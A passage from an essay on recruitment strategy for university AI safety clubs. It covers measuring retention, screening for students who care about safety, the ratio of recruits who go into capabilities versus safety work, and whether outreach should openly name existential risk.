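Retention is harder to study because only people who apply can drop out. The 7,600 emails would produce about 76 applications from one version and 114 from the other. But distinguishing a retention rate of 60% from the 46% at Harvard and MIT would take nearly 200 participants per version.

Measuring the effect on careers would be harder still. If a tenth of applicants from either version eventually worked in AI safety, that would be 0.2% and 0.3% of the students emailed, and by the same formula, detecting the difference would take about 39,000 students per version. In *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?*, Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues (2020) traced the effects of a career-focused recruitment message in Zambia through to child malnutrition, but they were recruiting health workers directly into a job. A first-year undergraduate who joins a reading group may finish a degree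 and then a PhD before taking a job. Someone would have to track both groups, including the students who never replied, for most of a decade, and the organizers would have graduated by then.

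## Does it attract people who care about safety, and should a group state its fears openly?

A club that presents alignment as an interesting technical problem could get hundreds of applications and still fill up with students who would be just as happy making AI more powerful. Organizers worried about this from the beginning, but they disagreed about how to screen applicants for concern about safety and how openly to state their own fears when recruiting.

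### Screening out people who only like AI

In the comments on *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*, the organizer who defended the introductory course's slow start said that many students in the clubs' research programme, which paired 20 students with mentors, seemed excited about AI but indifferent to safety. The organizer saw some benefit in this, since a club gets a chance to persuade people who would otherwise have gone into capabilities research (work that makes AI systems more powerful). But the organizer thought it made little sense to use the club's resources to teach machine learning to people who would take the skills elsewhere, and advised putting safety material first if many participants were finishing a course without engaging with it.

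This conflicts with the same clubs' plan to introduce interpretability sooner, because teaching the technical material earlier keeps the enthusiasts, including those the organizer hoped would leave. Some topics avoid the conflict. Goal misgeneralization, which was popular with participants, is both a technical puzzle and a major reason to worry about AI.

The Oxford organizers held back research projects for a similar reason. Machine learning students want research experience so much that a club offering it at the start can't easily tell who cares about safety. Josh Clymer, who wanted safety clubs to advertise skills and careers, replied that a club could first require a training course with real papers and coding assignments, and see how much each participant cared about safety before admitting anyone to a project. But ambitious students who know that a research place depends on their concern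 will probably express it whether or not they feel it. Clymer also thought the social atmosphere might matter most, if members talked about AI risk a lot and invited safety researchers to dinner.

### What keeps people in the field?

Jeyapragasan argued in *AI Safety Field Building vs. EA CB* that a large portion, and maybe most, of the people working full-time on existential risk from AI are not motivated mainly by impartial altruism. If that's right, a club loses little by not appealing to altruism. Jeyapragasan also thought, though not confidently, that the students who became most involved were asking how to reduce the risk as much as possible rather than which part of the problem was most stimulating. The clubs may have made curious students worried, or the students who stayed may have been the ones who were already worried.

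Jeyapragasan had two doubts about doing without altruism. The first was that strong ethical commitments might matter more for lasting career changes than alarm or amazement at what AI can do. The second was that the self-interested case might fail, because one person's chance of making a difference is so small that someone who mainly wants a good life should spend their time on something else. People without altruistic motives might realize this and leave.

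The technical pitch partly answers the second doubt. Someone who enjoys alignment research has a reason to do it even if they don't believe they personally will save the world. But enjoyment gives them no reason to turn down a capabilities job with equally interesting problems and a higher salary.

*The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal, 2026) collects accounts of what influenced people, including former members of the Harvard club, whose work Bergal, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, considers valuable. Adam Kaufman of Redwood Research credited being around clever people who planned to work on AI safety, and a conversation at a club retreat. Gabriel Wu, who later directed the club and went to OpenAI, emphasized that older members believed in him and kept encouraging him to apply for things. Neither listed interest in the problems among the most important influences. Interest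 plays a bigger role in Neel Nanda's account, but only after Nanda had joined Anthropic and found that interpretability was a great fit. Staying in the field was then close to inevitable. Bergal chose these people partly because their careers had gone well, so their accounts don't show how often any of these influences works.

Rob Gledhill, who worked on support for city and national groups at the Centre for Effective Altruism, thought EA groups were still worth running alongside AI safety groups. In *Why EA Community building*, Gledhill argued that:

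- the question of how to do the most good attracts talented people whom an AI safety group would miss, and vice versa;
- it would be good to have people with EA values making decisions at the critical moments in AI development;
- some good organizers are better suited to one kind of group than the other;
- if the risks from AI turn out differently from what EAs expect, a network of people who care about EA ideas will still be useful.

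Gledhill wanted EA groups to say openly and early on that many people's best guess about what matters most is AI safety. One commenter disliked the impression that EA groups existed to supply AI safety with recruits. The commenter also thought Gledhill had left out a benefit of community, that it helps people keep their values when they work somewhere that rewards different ones. This benefit seems especially relevant to a safety researcher inside an AI company.

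Bergal's figures partly support Gledhill. In a 2023 survey of 329 people working on catastrophic risks, or fairly likely to do so, 25% named a university group among their top four career influences, more than any other influence. Most of those influences dated from 2020 to 2022, when people commonly came to AI safety through EA. But Coefficient Giving found some of the respondents through organizations that do this sort of recruiting, which probably raised the 25% figure.

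### How many recruits end up in capabilities research?

Nobody commenting on Jeyapragasan's post had data on this. One person guessed one capabilities researcher for every 10 to 50 safety researchers, with 20 as their best single guess, because university safety groups mostly attract people who were already interested in AI. They added that they didn't really trust their numbers. Another would have been surprised if the capabilities share were that low. Others knew people who had gone through safety programmes, couldn't or wouldn't get safety jobs, and took capabilities jobs instead.

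Jeyapragasan thought that recruiting could do good even if it produced more than ten new capabilities researchers for each new safety researcher, because AI was already attracting so much interest. A commenter on Bergal's post illustrated the reasoning with invented numbers. If there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a programme adds 500 to each group, the ratio falls from 10:1 to 7:1. This is an improvement if the ratio is what matters, but it is less reassuring if the main problem is how little time is left, because the 500 extra capabilities researchers would shorten that time.

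The best available figures come from MATS, a programme that pairs aspiring safety researchers with mentors. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) reports a survey answered by 72 alumni of the first four programmes, or 46% of the total. Of the respondents, 78% were working on alignment or on controlling AI systems, and only one (1.4%) was working on capabilities. MATS separately listed three alumni working on capabilities, two of whom had answered too late for the statistics. Two of the three worked on pretraining at Anthropic, one of them combining it with alignment, and the third was working on start-ups meant to help AI safety. It isn't obvious whether all of these jobs should count as capabilities work or as safety work.

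In the comments on Bergal's post, someone who appeared to work at MATS cited later career data showing eight alumni in safety jobs for each one in capabilities, while the survey implied about 56 to one. People who had left the field may have been less likely to answer the survey, or more alumni may have moved since. Even eight to one is far better than Jeyapragasan's threshold. But the student groups' ratio is probably worse, because MATS takes people who have already decided to try safety research, while a first-year reading group recruits through posters.

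There is little reason to think an appeal to danger or duty would solve this, since being very worried about AI has not stopped people from building it. Another commenter pointed out that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all came, loosely speaking, out of efforts to get people working on existential risk, and thought those efforts were probably harmful overall if the companies are counted. Bergal replied that anyone who blames the movement for the companies should also credit it with the work on catastrophic risk, and that without the movement the world would face the same dangers with less awareness of them.

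### Are the appealing problems the important ones?

Even a recruit who stays in safety may choose a problem for the wrong reason. John Wentworth (2024), in *The Field of AI Alignment*, argued that the field selects for problems that are easy to make progress on. In Wentworth's example, a new researcher, Alice, spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to another area. Another newcomer, Bob, works on debate, a proposal for supervising AI systems by having them argue against each other, and produces some small but tangible results. He carries on because the results encourage him and funders can see them. If this happens across a whole field, most of the researchers will be working on problems like Bob's, whether or not those problems matter.

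Wentworth criticized the student clubs for recruiting fairly ordinary science and engineering undergraduates, and thought the hard problems needed people at about the level of a physics postdoc. This partly supports HAIST's selectiveness, although HAIST's standard was much lower.

An EA Forum writer made a related complaint about interpretability, which had been HAIST's most popular topic. Understanding the inside of a network also helps companies find its inefficiencies. The writer's example was a team that used interpretability benchmarks to guide the design of a faster alternative to part of the standard language model. Researchers may be more enthusiastic about such work because they can tell themselves it is purely for safety.

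Reviewers who returned to Wentworth's post a year later were divided. One thought that much of what Wentworth criticized was a sensible preference for solvable problems, and that Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of MATS participants. Another found the post insightful but thought people could do great alignment work by following their curiosity, if their research taste was good enough. That condition is hard for a student club to meet, because a second-year undergraduate doesn't yet have much research taste and depends on the organizers to put the right problems on the reading list.

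A separate criticism was that the field was recruiting too many researchers of any kind. In *AI Safety's Talent Pipeline is Over-optimised for Researchers*, Clay (2025) counted more than 20 full-time training fellowships in AI safety, only three of them for non-researchers. Clay cited a survey of 25 EA leaders in which the most wanted skills were leadership, policy expertise and media engagement. Clay thought programmes were choosing people for research ability and then filling other jobs from the same pool, and that young people were concluding that research was the only way into the field.

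People with hiring experience disagreed with part of this. One said they could train a researcher to be an adequate manager but couldn't give a business graduate the technical understanding to set priorities, and a former civil servant agreed. So a technical background may be useful well outside research. That doesn't mean a club should advertise only research, and the imbalance has continued. A career review on the EA Forum by 80,000 Hours, an EA careers organization, gives an estimate of about 2,000 research fellows trained in 2026 and about 300 others.

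### From leaving out "existential risk" to naming it

In 2022 the organizer at Georgia Tech had suggested keeping "existential risk" out of publicity. By August 2024 most organizers had gone the other way. About 15 of them met at a workshop and voted on a list of claims, including these:

| Claim | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising should explicitly mention existential or catastrophic risk | 9 | 0.5 |
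| Outreach should be as truthful as possible, "including being ~doomy" | 3.5 | 8 |
| Groups should select for talent over motivation | 3 | 9 |

The first two votes are compatible, though they look inconsistent. A club can say that it worries about catastrophe without telling freshmen that its president expects to die by 2030. The second claim was also badly worded for a vote. It combined honesty with gloom, so anyone who objected only to the gloom had to vote against being as truthful as possible. Eight people wanted to discuss the second claim further.

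In discussion, the organizers agreed on being upfront but wanted freedom over the wording, which could range from "existential risks" to "risks from advanced AI". The second phrase is vague enough that a student could expect a meeting about biased hiring software. Something similar happened in Buenos Aires, where a new group initially played down catastrophe and a physics professor came to learn about reducing bias in her research. She kept attending and found the subject much bigger than she had expected, so the vagueness did no harm in her case.

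The example in the third vote was an applicant to a technical course who was highly motivated to learn but had no experience in computer science or machine learning. Most organizers didn't want to reject that person, which departs somewhat from Harvard's focus on strong technical students. But the vote doesn't show that they preferred altruists to people who just liked the subject.

Stating fears openly can harm students as well as recruitment. *The Short Timelines Strategy for AI Safety University Groups*, advice from early 2025, warned organizers that members might become increasingly distressed as AI advanced, and that emotional support could become a group's most important function. Hiding a club's fears until week four doesn't avoid this problem, and it means students learn of them after making friends there, when it is harder to leave.

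### A broad club at British Columbia

*Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group* describes a club that Lucy and Josh founded at the University of British Columbia in 2024. Its publicity defined AI safety broadly, from extinction to bias, misinformation and deepfakes. Lucy and Josh had hoped to excite one to three students, but more than 50 people came to the launch and about 50 took part in programmes during the year. Most members cared mainly about present-day harms, consistently outnumbering those worried about extinction, and the founders struggled with them over what to discuss. The founders advised anyone who wants a club about catastrophic risk to start small, establish that focus, and expand afterwards.

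Josh had expected strong arguments about AI risk to be enough to make many students change careers. To check, the club asked participants in its technical introductory course to rate, from 1 to 5, how much they agreed that they intended to pursue a career reducing catastrophic risks from AI. The average was 3.41 among the 22 people who answered after the first session and 3.69 among the 16 who answered after the seventh. The median was 3.5 both times.

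Josh thought this suggested a modest effect at most, though it is also compatible with no effect. The answers were anonymous, so they can't be matched, but suppose the 16 people at the end were all among the original 22 and none changed their minds. The first scores add up to 22 × 3.41 ≈ 75 and the last to 16 × 3.69 ≈ 59, so the six people who left would account for the remaining 16 points, an average of about 2.7 each. If six less interested people dropped out, as one would expect of them, the average would rise by this much without the course persuading anyone.

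When Lucy and Josh wrote, about seven former participants were working in AI safety, and the two guessed that the club had helped at least some of them get there. Josh's explanations for why there weren't more involved opportunity as much as motive: paid places are scarce, Vancouver has no significant AI safety organizations, the university has few interested faculty, and some students need a reliable income. Students were also slow to take up the technical work. Nobody completed an optional project the club offered over the reading break, and only two people came to a later mini-hackathon, held the week before finals.

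### Georgia Tech moves away from technical detail

Georgia Tech's club had started with technical advertising in 2022, and its organizers later thought that its introductory course was good at finding committed members but bad at producing many of them. Yixiong and Parv, in *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*, estimated that more than 90% of the engaged members in 2024–25 had taken the course, but that fewer than 20% of those who took it became engaged members. The club's hackathon track on testing language models, a purely technical event, did rather better. About half the people who submitted projects went on to take the course or become engaged members, though anyone who finishes a hackathon project is already unusually keen.

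The following year, Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative placed more than 15 members in paid fellowships and full-time jobs, including at METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. The organizers noticed that almost everyone who had completed a competitive fellowship, or was likely to stay in the field, had expressed interest in AI safety early on. They concluded that they should find such people quickly and spend a lot of one-on-one time with them. This fits the view that the course mostly identifies people who already care, though students who showed early interest also got more of the organizers' attention.

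Technical groups kept 50% of their participants to the end, and policy groups kept 85%. Harvard and MIT had seen the same pattern in 2022, so the gap is probably not due to chance, but it may reflect who was in the groups. Georgia Tech's policy groups were more selective, accepting about 23% of applicants in the autumn compared with 39% for technical groups, and they had a larger share of non-students.

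The organizers decided to spend more of the curriculum on strategy and on why AI safety matters, and less on technical problems and papers. They wanted visiting speakers to do the same, because audiences had found the talks explaining technical papers narrow and hard to follow. HAIST had drawn the opposite lesson from its own dropouts in 2022. Both could be right about their own students, since Harvard's groups had facilitators who did research on the material and could explain it. Each club was also reacting to the curriculum it had just used, and neither tried both curricula on similar groups.

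The two clubs that first gave the advice now take different approaches. AISST, as HAIST is now called, still presented its introductory course "from a technical perspective" in the spring of 2026. The course expected applicants to know the basics of machine learning, had participants read research papers, and left governance to a separate fellowship. It typically accepts about half of more than a hundred applicants. But AISST also states the danger openly. Its *Summer AI Safety Intro Fellowships in Boston and Online*, from 2025, called reducing catastrophic risks from powerful AI one of the most important problems of our time.

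MIT AI Alignment's *Get Involved* now advertises an autumn 2026 course meant to help students understand "why the field matters". The course starts with where AI development is heading, the evidence that current systems are misaligned and the ways misalignment could cause harm. It then covers technical approaches, followed by policy and careers. Applicants need no background.

By July 2026, only 37 of the top 100 American universities had an AI safety group, according to AI Safety Seeding Initiative's *Help us launch AI safety university groups*. The organization looks for students to start groups at the others. In a short first call, it checks how much they know about AI safety and whether they take initiative, have time, and share the mission.
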